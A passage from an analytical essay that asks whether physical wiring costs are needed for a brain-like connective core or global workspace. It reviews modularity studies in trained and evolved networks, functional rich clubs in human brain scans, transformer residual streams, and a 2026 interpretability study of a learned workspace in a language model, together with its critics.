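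Hubs can influence which oscillators in a network synchronise. The review *Chimera states* (2014) describes simulations of networks in which a few oscillators had far more connections than the rest. These hubs were more likely to synchronise than the less connected oscillators, whereas in ordinary random networks all oscillators seemed equally likely to synchronise.

Shanahan's *A Spiking Neuron Model of Cortical Broadcast and Competition* describes a model that does broadcast, using a workspace built in by hand. The workspace consists of interconnected regions of spiking neurons that sustain and spread a pattern of activity but can still take up new patterns from outside. The populations that compete to influence it inhibit one another, and top-down feedback amplifies some of them. A list of hubs would not reveal the inhibition and amplification that produce this competition. Connor and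 Shanahan (2010) later presented a similar model with random connections in *A computational model of a global neuronal workspace with stochastic connections*.

Another of his models is wired more like the trained networks. In *Dynamical Complexity in Small-World Networks of Spiking Neurons*, Shanahan joins dense clusters with random connections, much as in his book's recipe, and measures the activity's causal density, which is the number of significant influences that parts of the network have on each other. A high count can show that the clusters interact, but not that they take turns, since many influences can operate at once.

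### A relay and a shared store

Interconnected hubs are not sufficient for a core that does what Shanahan wants, because they can relay messages without any competition. A network could have ten modules, each with one hub, and a connection between every pair of hubs. Whenever a module produces a message, its hub sends it to the other hubs, which deliver it to their own modules. The hubs form a perfect rich club, and all traffic between modules goes through them. But the hubs in this example can handle any number of messages at once. If all ten modules send messages together, each module receives the other nine messages, and no coalition has to win.

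Real hubs have limited capacity, but this limit need not make them select one message. An overloaded hub might instead add several messages together so that none can be recovered. To select one message and suppress the others, the hubs need some form of inhibition or control.

The signs of the weights between hubs affect whether the hubs can be active together. Suppose two hub units receive inputs of 1.0 and 0.9, and their activities start at 0 and adjust gradually, staying between 0 and 1. If the units are connected to each other with weights of −2, the one with the larger input suppresses the other, and they settle at 1 and 0. If the weights are +2, both settle at 1. An analysis that ignores signs, as Beyh and colleagues' hub analysis did, would produce the same graph for both networks.

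A system can have competition and global broadcast without a hub among its modules. For example, ten modules with no connections between them could share a store that holds one message at a time. The module with the strongest signal writes to the store, and all ten then read the message. This is essentially the blackboard architecture on which Baars modelled his theory.

If we count the store as a node, it is a hub, because it connects to everything. The network is then a star, which still fails Shanahan's stricter definition. In a brain, though, the store would have to consist of neurons, and these would probably need connections to each other to hold a message, so the store might look very much like a connective core.

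We can avoid the objection by giving each module its own copy of the store and connecting every pair of modules directly. The module with the strongest signal inhibits the others and sends its message to all of them. This allows competition and broadcast without making any node more central than the others. But linking every pair takes many more connections than a shared centre, as it did for Shanahan's brain processes. A core therefore lets a workspace use fewer connections, though a workspace doesn't strictly require one.

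### Modules that do not specialise

A workspace also needs specialists to connect, and the modules in a wiring diagram may not be specialists. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested this with two recurrent modules. In their main example, each module had 25 densely connected units, and a fraction p of the 625 possible connections in each direction between the modules was present. Each module received an image of a different handwritten digit. The network had to report one of the two digits, and which one depended on whether one was odd and the other even. The modules could therefore divide the work, with each recognising its own digit and passing on a single bit for whether that digit was odd or even.

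For this design,

Q = (1 − p) / ( 2(1 + p) )

which is 0 when every possible connection exists and approaches 0.5 as the connections between the modules disappear. Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways. They trained a decoder to read each digit from each module, disabled modules to see which digit the network could no longer identify, and compared a module's activity across trials in which one digit stayed the same.

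All three measures gave similar results. The modules specialised only weakly, even when Q was above 0.4. At a Q of 0.4, the modules can still have about 69 connections between them in each direction, far more than the task needs. Specialisation rose sharply only near the maximum Q. At a Q of 0.49, only about six connections remain in each direction.

This matters for seRNNs because the evidence that they contain modules is largely structural. Their goal-coding clusters suggest some division of labour, but every unit in an seRNN receives the same input. When Béna and Goodman gave both digits to both modules, the modules specialised much less, and did so mainly when each was too small to recognise both digits by itself.

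Other results give more support to the idea that physical limits produce specialised modules. Specialisation was stronger when modules had fewer neurons or fewer connections between them, provided the two digits varied independently. A wiring cost could have a similar effect by removing long connections between modules.

Competition can also create specialized groups of neurons directly. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026), groups of neurons compete for inputs during training, and their activity comes to match particular classes of input without any explicit constraint on the architecture. The study also reports that forcing the weights into separate clusters reduced accuracy and did not give the clusters meaningful roles, so separate wiring and specialized roles can have different causes.

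In Béna and Goodman's networks with many connections between modules, specialisation also dropped within a trial as soon as the modules began to communicate, because each then held information about the other's digit. A working core should have the same effect whenever it broadcasts. Researchers looking for a core would need to measure specialisation at every time step, since an average over the trial could hide the drop.

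### A functional rich club in the human brain

If hubs in the wiring diagram form the workspace, they should also be the regions where information comes together during mental activity. Deco, Vidaurre and Kringelbach (2021), in *Revisiting the global workspace orchestrating the hierarchical organization of the human brain*, looked for such regions in brain scans of 1,003 people at rest and during seven tasks. They estimated information flow from region X to region Y by how much better they could predict Y's next activity from the past activity of both regions than from Y's past alone.

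They then searched for what they call a functional rich club. The score of a set of regions is

score = flow within the set + total flow into its members − total flow out of its members

The search starts with the region that has the greatest inflow and adds regions as long as the set scores significantly higher than similar sets. Deco and colleagues found one such set, or club, for rest and one for each of seven tasks, and defined the global workspace as the regions that belong to all eight.

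On a map of 80 regions, this left eight: the left precuneus, left posterior cingulate cortex, both isthmus cingulate cortices, left nucleus accumbens, left putamen, right hippocampus and right amygdala. An ordinary rich club, calculated from the nerve fibres on the same map, included the precuneus, thalamus and superior frontal cortex on both sides, the left superior parietal cortex, the left insula and the right isthmus cingulate. The paper gives the size of this rich club as ten regions but lists nine.

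Only two of the eight regions in the functional workspace, the left precuneus and the right isthmus cingulate, also belong to the anatomical club. Eight regions picked at random from the 80 would include at least two from the club about a quarter of the time. On this evidence, anatomical hubs are a poor guide to the functional workspace. The match is a little better with the 12-region club from *Rich-club in the brain's macrostructure*, described earlier, which includes three of the eight (the left precuneus, left putamen and right hippocampus).

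This does not necessarily refute Shanahan, however. Regions score higher when they receive a lot of information and send out little, so a region that broadcasts strongly, as a connective core is supposed to, would score lower. In the version of workspace theory that Deco and colleagues discuss, a winning signal also "ignites" distant areas within about 100 to 200 milliseconds. They did not study this stage because their brain scans were too slow to capture it well. Their club may therefore be where information gathers, while the broadcast happens elsewhere or too fast for the scans to detect.

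Deco and colleagues also tested their resting-state club by removing regions from a computer model of the brain. Removing ten members disrupted the flow of information much more than removing ten non-members, even when they chose the non-members from regions with high inflow. They had to remove at least five members to do more damage than removing the same number of non-members, so a test that silenced one hub at a time could miss the club's importance. These results depend on how realistic the model is, and its flow pattern had a correlation of 0.6 with the pattern in the scans.

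### Tests for a trained network

Trained networks are much easier to experiment on than brains, because researchers can silence any unit and measure every unit's activity exactly. Three tests together would give strong evidence about whether a network has a connective core.

One test is to remove the hubs, as suggested earlier for the bioRNN. Removing any strong unit does damage, so the comparison has to be with units that have the same total connection weight but keep most of it within one module. The researcher would train the network on some tasks that a single module can solve and others that combine information from several. If the hubs carry traffic between modules, removing them should mainly harm the tasks that need several modules. Removing several hubs at once would be wise, given the fault tolerance that Deco and colleagues found.

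Decoding can show whether information spreads between modules. The researcher gives a stimulus to only one module and trains a separate decoder to identify the stimulus from another module's activity. If the decoder succeeds when the hubs are active but fails when they are silenced, the hubs were delivering the information. This test is useless in the standard seRNN task, where every unit receives the stimulus. It also cannot distinguish a core from a relay, because both deliver information.

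The decisive test for competition is to give two modules different stimuli at the same time and try to decode both stimuli throughout the network. In a relay, both can be decoded everywhere. In a core of Shanahan's kind, one should be decodable everywhere and the other only in the module that received it, and a small change in their relative strength should sometimes switch which one spreads.

| | Effect of removing the hubs | Two stimuli at once |
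|---|---|---|
| Relay | combined tasks fail | both readable everywhere |
| Copies of a store in every module | no hubs to remove | only the winner readable everywhere |
| Connective core | combined tasks fail | only the winner readable everywhere |

Average accuracy could be misleading. Suppose each stimulus has two possible values and a decoder applied to a third module identifies each one correctly 75% of the time. The module might carry only one stimulus per trial, each on half the trials, so that the decoder reads that one perfectly and guesses the other. Or it might always carry both, but noisily. The decoder would never get both wrong in the first case, but would get both wrong on about 6% of trials in the second if its errors were independent. The researcher therefore needs to compare the decoder's two answers on each trial.

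The task could also cause a limit of one message. If training rewards the network only for reporting one stimulus, it may learn to discard the other whether or not it has hubs. Running the same test on an equally accurate network without hubs would help rule this out.

Published work on spatially trained networks comes closest to running the removal test. Zhang and colleagues removed whole modules from a network trained with a wiring cost, and Liu, Gan and Tegmark disabled modules in a BIMT network. These experiments show what the modules contribute, but they don't compare hubs with equally strong units. Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues used a form of decoding to look for goal-coding units in seRNNs, but in their task it can't show information spreading between modules. None of these groups report a limit on simultaneous broadcast among their main findings. Neither do Beyh and colleagues,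 whose evidence for a rich club in the bioRNN is structural.

The bioRNN would be convenient for all three tests. Its stimulus enters only through the visual units, so an experimenter could add a second stimulus through the units for another sense and train the network to use both.

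## Networks trained without a cost on length

Premise 4 is that networks trained without a wiring cost lack a connective core. Whether the earlier premises support it at all depends on what it means for physical constraints to "force" a core.

### What "force" could mean

Several networks trained with BIMT learned their tasks under a wiring cost but split into parallel modules with no links between them, rather than developing a core. They are counterexamples to the word in its strongest sense, which is that a wiring cost is enough to produce a core in every network that learns its task.

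The word could also mean that a core requires the cost. A single network that formed a core without any penalty on length would disprove this claim too. The conclusion about AI depends on this meaning. Even if a wiring cost always produced a core, other causes might also produce one, so nothing would follow about networks trained without the cost.

A more plausible claim is that the cost makes a core the likely solution once a network is large and its task requires distant parts to exchange information. No single network could refute this claim. Training networks of several sizes, as proposed earlier, would test it if matched networks were also trained without the cost. The claim would fail if cores were no more common under the cost, or if the difference did not grow with size. None of the spatial studies described so far made this comparison. Even a positive result would be weak evidence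 about whether a particular AI model has a core. For example, if cores formed in 80% of large networks trained with the cost and 60% of those trained without it, most of the networks trained without it would still have a core.

### Modules from other causes

Modules, at least, can form without a penalty on length. L1-regularized networks became more modular during training, and Bullinaria's simulated networks evolved modules under a limit on the number of connections.

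Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) made a well-known case for connection costs in *The Evolutionary Origins of Modularity*. They simulated the evolution of feedforward networks whose task was to detect whether the left and right halves of an eight-pixel artificial retina both contained an object. They selected some populations for performance alone and others for both performance and low connection cost. After 25,000 generations, typical modularity (Q) was 0.18 without the connection cost and 0.42 with it. The left and right inputs ended up in different modules in 56% of the runs with the cost and in none of the runs without it.

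In the main experiment, Clune, Mouret and Lipson used the sum of the squared connection lengths as the cost, and placed each network's nodes to minimize that sum. They got similar results when the cost was the number of connections, so penalizing length was not essential. The task only requires combining the two halves of the retina once, near the output, so a network gains little from a core of several linked hubs.

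Changing goals can do the same job. In *Spontaneous Evolution of Modularity and Network Motifs*, Kashtan and Alon (2005) evolved circuits of simple logic gates with four inputs, X, Y, Z and W. One goal was

(X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W)

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Every 20 generations, they switched between this goal and another that had OR in place of AND. Both goals need the same two XOR results, so a circuit that computes them in separate parts can adapt by changing only the part that combines them. Modular circuits evolved under the switching goals, whereas circuits with a fixed goal were usually not modular. The modules also tended to disappear once the goal stopped changing, so they depended on a history of varied demands.

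Yang, Joglekar and colleagues (2019), in *Task Representations in Neural Networks Trained to Perform Many Cognitive Tasks*, trained recurrent networks of 256 units on the 20 tasks that *Growing Brains* later used. They measured how much each unit's activity varied within each task and found clusters of units with similar profiles. Silencing a cluster mainly impaired the tasks in which its units were active. The units had no positions. The clustering depended on the function that turns a unit's summed input into its activity. Clusters were clear when activity could not be negative, and much weaker with the hyperbolic tangent, which allows negative values.

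In *Flexible Multitask Computation in Recurrent Networks Utilizes Shared Dynamical Motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) studied what such clusters compute. They found patterns of activity that the network reused in different tasks. For example, the network used the same ring of stable states in every task that required it to remember an angle, with one point on the ring for each angle. When activity could not be negative, separate clusters of units produced these patterns, and silencing a cluster impaired the tasks in which the network used its pattern. The network could also learn new tasks quickly by recombining patterns it already had.

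These clusters are functional, so they may not correspond to modules in the wiring. But silencing them has specific effects, which is better evidence of specialists than a high Q. A network can evidently acquire specialists without a length penalty. It is harder to tell whether it also acquires something that connects them, and the best-studied case is a kind of network in which hub units have no obvious use.

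### A common vector instead of hubs

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer divides text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, or vector, for each one. Its layers process this vector in turn. Each layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back:

new vector = old vector + output of the layer

Each layer adds its output to a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. In a model with 60 layers, the stream connects all 1,770 pairs of an earlier and a later layer. A result from layer 3 is as available to layer 50 as to layer 4, unless something in between overwrites it. Layers also contain attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens. A head can copy from a token 1,000 places back as directly as from the previous one. The training loss doesn't penalize either kind of distance.

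In the spatial networks, hubs were supposed to provide short paths between parts that could not all be linked directly. Here the design already includes short paths, so training does not have to create hub units to provide them. If the stream counts as a node, the graph is a star, as with the shared store in the earlier thought experiment, and it does not meet Shanahan's stricter definition for the same reason.

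Counting the connections of single units would also not show how the stream carries information, because one message can be spread across several units. Suppose a stream has two units, each holding one number. One layer writes the message 3 by adding 3 to both numbers. Another writes the message 1 by adding 1 to the first number and subtracting 1 from the second. The stream then holds (4, 2). A later layer can recover the first message as half the sum, (4 + 2)/2 = 3, and the second as half the difference, (4 − 2)/2 = 1. Setting the second number to zero would turn both readings into 2, so silencing one unit damages both messages. To remove only one message, an experimenter has to remove a direction, which is a pattern across all the units.

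So a transformer could have something that works like a workspace without a hub unit. But the residual stream alone is not a workspace in Baars's sense, because that also requires a limit on what gets in. Every layer can write to the stream, and many messages can share it, as in the relay described earlier.

### Workspaces by design

*Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021) describes networks with such a limit, in which specialist modules share a small number of memory slots. At each step, the specialists do their own processing, compete to write to the slots, and then all read the updated slots. With 64 specialists and 8 slots, writing and reading take 2 × 64 × 8 = 1,024 comparisons, while comparing every specialist with every other takes 64 × 63 = 4,032. Shanahan attributes the same saving to a core, but in wire rather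 than computation.

Specialists compete for a slot by score. Suppose four specialists have scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The usual method, softmax, converts these into shares of 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%, and the slot stores a mixture in those proportions. A stricter version keeps only the highest scores. If it keeps just one, only the first specialist fills the slot. In one test, transformers with a shared workspace were better than ordinary ones at determining whether three clusters of points form an equilateral triangle.

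Ordinary attention also uses softmax, so tokens already compete for attention weight. But each head computes its weights separately at each position, so different heads and positions can attend to different tokens. In the design of Goyal and colleagues, the limited channel makes all positions read from the same few tokens.

A controller network can also select which module may use the workspace at each step. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen (2025) trained one in *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace*. It learned to add two numbers by sending the first through a module that adds 1, as many times as necessary. The system did better than a standard transformer on additions it had not seen in training.

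As with Shanahan's robot controller, designers put these workspaces in by hand, so they don't contradict premise 4.

### A workspace that may have been learned

The strongest candidate for a learned workspace comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) searched the residual stream of the company's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for content the model could put into words, then tested whether it behaved like the contents of a workspace.

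Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the stream at a given layer would affect the final layer, at the same token and at all later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 texts:

J = average of ( change in the final vector / change in the vector at this layer )

Each layer has its own table of numbers, called J. Combined with the model's rule for turning a final vector into words, J gives one direction in the stream for every token in the vocabulary. Pushing the stream along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" at some later point. Averaging over many texts is meant to separate this general tendency from whatever the model is about to say in one text. The J-space is Gurnee and colleagues' name for the content that a small number of these directions can express.

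To test what the J-space does, the researchers swapped one concept for another and left the rest of the vector unchanged. For instance, the model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but its direction is active in the middle layers. When they replaced it with the direction for "ant", the answer changed to 6.

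| Property tested | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report | swap the J-space part of a concept the model has chosen | new concept among the top five answers in 59% of trials |
| Report | swap the rest of that concept's representation | 5% of trials |
| Reasoning | swap an unspoken intermediate step | answer changes to match in 70% of trials |
| Broadcast | make the same swap for questions that use the concept differently | answer changes to match in 76 of 192 trials |
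| Selectivity | swap the language of a passage, then ask about the language | answer changes in nearly every trial |
| Selectivity | make the same swap, then have the model continue the passage | almost no effect |

The difference between the first two rows is striking because the J-space part carries only 6–7% of the variance in a concept's representation. The last two rows fit the division of labour in workspace theory. After a swap from Spanish to French, the model named a French author when asked for one in the passage's language, but kept writing in Spanish. That comparison used only eight passages. The broadcast result is also weaker than the table's other figures. The swap succeeded in 40% of trials, or 53% at double strength, and worked much better for countries than for numbers.

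Removing the ten most active directions at each token, over a broad band of layers, had equally selective effects. The model's accuracy on questions that need an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero, but it still judged sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for broadcast in the weights. In the middle layers, the part of each layer that processes tokens separately amplified J-space directions about ten times as much as random ones. When the researchers disabled the 1% of attention heads that best relayed J-space content, the model's rate of reporting a concept planted in its stream dropped from 54% to 9%. Disabling the same number of random heads did not reduce the rate. These heads are the closest thing in the study to connector hubs, since many contents depend on a few components, but they relay content between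 tokens rather than between specialist modules.

Gurnee and colleagues hold that the J-space has many of a workspace's functions but only some of its architecture, which is a narrower claim than their title suggests. They found no clearly separate modules, and what broadcast there is happens within one pass through the layers, without the loops that workspace theory places in the brain.

### What the commentators and critics answer

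Dehaene and Naccache, the neuroscientists who developed the neuronal version of workspace theory, welcomed the result. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they suggest that a workspace may be a universal solution to the problem of flexible processing, reached by both brains and machines. Their theory predicts special workspace neurons with long fibres, whereas the J-space is spread over ordinary units that also carry other content. They think the brain's physical constraints probably favoured such neurons. On this view, which is nearly the opposite of the argument from wiring cost to AI, wiring costs help explain the form a workspace takes in a brain, but a system without those costs can still have one.

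Anthropic invited outside comments and published them together as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In one, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues distinguish a mere set of accessible contents from a unified stream, in which contents share mechanisms and affect what enters next. They consider the evidence for a set strong and the evidence for a stream suggestive. They also point out that the lens selects directions for their influence on later output, so it is less surprising than it sounds that these directions have unusually wide influence. And if a system has no distinct modules, it is unclear what broadcasting to all of them would mean.

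Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how language models work internally, offers an explanation that needs no theory of consciousness. If many circuits produce a concept and many others use it, it is efficient for them all to use the same direction for it, much as programmers agree on a common data format. Nanda repeated the core experiments on another company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and accepts that models have a working memory of intermediate results. He takes no strong position on whether this memory should be called a global workspace.

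The neuroscientist Erik Hoel is much more critical of the study by Gurnee and colleagues. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, he argues that the study defines its workspace by what the model can report and then finds properties that naturally accompany reportability. He adds that Gurnee and colleagues admit they drew the workspace's upper boundary, where the last layers start preparing the next word, partly after the fact. He also cites someone else's early analysis of several open models, which did not show the sharp division into early, middle and late layers seen in Sonnet 4.5.

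Hoel is right that the method guarantees some link with report, but it does not guarantee the selectivity results. If the J-space merely held whatever drives the output, replacing Spanish with French should have affected the continuation of the passage at least as much as the answers to questions. The missing layer boundaries are a problem for the claim that the workspace occupies a distinct band of layers. They are less of a problem for the swaps, which Nanda could reproduce in a different model.

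In *Working Memory or Global Workspace*, the blogger izaktait makes the more basic objection that information in a transformer never returns to an earlier layer within a processing cycle, so nothing is broadcast back to the layers that supplied it. This is correct, and attention across tokens does not change it, because an attention head in layer 20 reads what earlier tokens had in their streams at layer 20. If the model works out an intermediate result in layer 70, layers 1 to 69 can use it only after the model has written a token that depends on it and that token has come back as input. Within a cycle, the broadcast therefore reaches only later layers. Whether that rules out a workspace depends on how much of Baars's cycle of competition and broadcast one considers essential.

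### Scarcity and competition

Shanahan's account of competition supports premise 4 better than the absence of hubs does. In that account, processes compete because the core has limited capacity, and the core is small because of wiring costs. If connections had no cost, every process could send its results to every other, and none would have to be excluded. A network trained without a wiring cost might therefore have enough communication between processes but still lack the competition that distinguishes a workspace from a relay.

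The width of the residual stream does not tightly limit how many messages it can carry at once. Suppose the stream has 10,000 numbers and the messages lie along random directions, which are almost at right angles to each other. When a layer reads one of m equally strong messages, the others add noise of about √(m/10,000) times the signal. The noise is about 5% of the signal with 25 messages and 50% with 2,500. If contents compete in such a model, the cause must be something other than the stream's width.

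Gurnee and colleagues found that only about 25 of their directions are active at once in the middle layers, and that together these account for at most 10% of the variance in the stream. Many of the 25 are near-synonyms or aspects of one idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of those it had read were detectable in the J-space at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. The old words quickly disappeared from it when the topic changed. Butlin and colleagues warn that the lens may underestimate capacity because it can only detect concepts that match a single token.

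A limit on capacity alone does not show competition. Workspace theorists look for ignition, a sudden switch in which one content takes over. To test for it, Gurnee and colleagues blended the input vectors for two countries in varying proportions and used the blends in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the stream changed smoothly with the proportions. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them as the proportions changed.

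Hoel dismisses this as the model simply settling on an interpretation. The researchers measured the switch in the whole stream, so it is neither an artefact of the lens nor specific to the J-space, and it may be a general property of the middle layers. The two countries were also competing interpretations of one word, so there was a reason for the model to select one even if it could represent both.

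The evidence for competition is weaker in a fairer test, which uses two separate contents. When told to think about two concepts at once, the model could represent both, even at the same token. It had trouble only when one was a multi-step arithmetic problem. In the two-stimulus test proposed earlier for a trained network, only one stimulus would spread through a core of Shanahan's kind, so the J-space looks more like a relay with limited capacity. Dehaene and Naccache likewise conclude that ignition still needs to be fully demonstrated.

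Scarce wiring is only one possible source of competition. Shanahan points out another, that a body can't move left and right at once. A language model produces one token at a time, which might similarly reward settling on one plan. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why some competition appears in a model trained without a penalty on connection length.

### AI is physical too

One could object that no AI model is free of physical constraints, since it runs on chips whose wires take up space and use energy. Teuscher, Gulbahce and Rohlf (2008), in *Assessing Random Dynamical Network Architectures for Nanoelectronics*, noted that wires had overtaken transistors as the main influence on chip performance, because signals take longer to cross a wire than transistors take to switch, and because wiring occupies more and more of the chip. Longer wires add delay and take up more area. A chip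 with only local wiring is cheap to make but communicates poorly across its whole width. The same conflict between wiring cost and communication produced hubs in the reconstructions of Chen and colleagues.

The resemblance between chips and brains can be measured. Rent's rule, named after an engineer at IBM, relates the number of elements n in a block of a circuit to the number of connections T that cross the block's boundary:

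T = c · n^p

Here c is a constant, and p, the Rent exponent, is higher when more of the wiring leaves the block. In a three-dimensional grid with links only between neighbours, a cube of 1,000 units (10 × 10 × 10) has 600 links through its faces. A cube of 20 × 20 × 20 has eight times as many units but only four times as many outgoing links, so p is 2/3. For a flat grid, p is 1/2. If connections were random, a small block's outgoing links would grow almost in proportion to its size, so p would be close to 1.

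Bassett, Greenfield and colleagues (2010) found in *Efficient Physical Embedding of Topologically Complex Information Processing Networks in Brains and Computer Circuits* that a computer chip, the nervous system of *C. elegans* and the human brain all followed the rule. All three kept their wiring short, but not as short as possible, because their connections were more complex than a purely local layout allows. This suggests that evolution and engineering reached similar compromises. The chip result concerns its physical wires, not the connections that a neural network learns while running on it.

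The connections in these networks are numbers in memory. Changing a weight from 0.1 to 0.9 doesn't move any wires, and an ordinary chip usually takes as long to multiply by a weight of zero as by any other weight. Standard training therefore doesn't favor connections that would be short on the chip. Hardware influences AI models mainly through their designers, who choose architectures that run fast on existing machines.

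In some networks, however, hardware limits affect training. Large models often contain many small subnetworks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model in which a layer of this kind has 256 experts spread over eight groups of processors, and each token uses eight experts. Traffic between groups is slow, so the router can send each token to at most four groups. This works like a crude limit on distance during training, so it could affect which experts learn to work together. But all the experts write their results to the common stream, which removes the need for hubs among them.

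Chips designed to imitate neurons match a wiring cost more closely. In *Mosaic*, Dalgaty, Moro and colleagues (2024) describe hardware made of small tiles, where a signal between distant tiles has to pass through others on the way. They trained spiking networks for it with a penalty on long-range connections, and estimate that routing is at least ten times as efficient as on comparable hardware. The penalty reflects a real wiring cost in the hardware. The recent studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Shakiba and colleagues also penalize learned weights for distance, but the distances are simulated and the networks have at most a few hundred units.

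If hardware like this became common, large networks might be trained under something close to a brain's wiring cost, which would make it practical to compare large networks with and without the cost. For now, the physical costs of AI hardly affect the learned weights, so they don't support the claim that a wiring cost is necessary. That claim is more plausible for hubs than for workspaces. There is little reason to expect interconnected hub units in transformers, but the J-space has several functions of a workspace without them, although competition is its weakest point.
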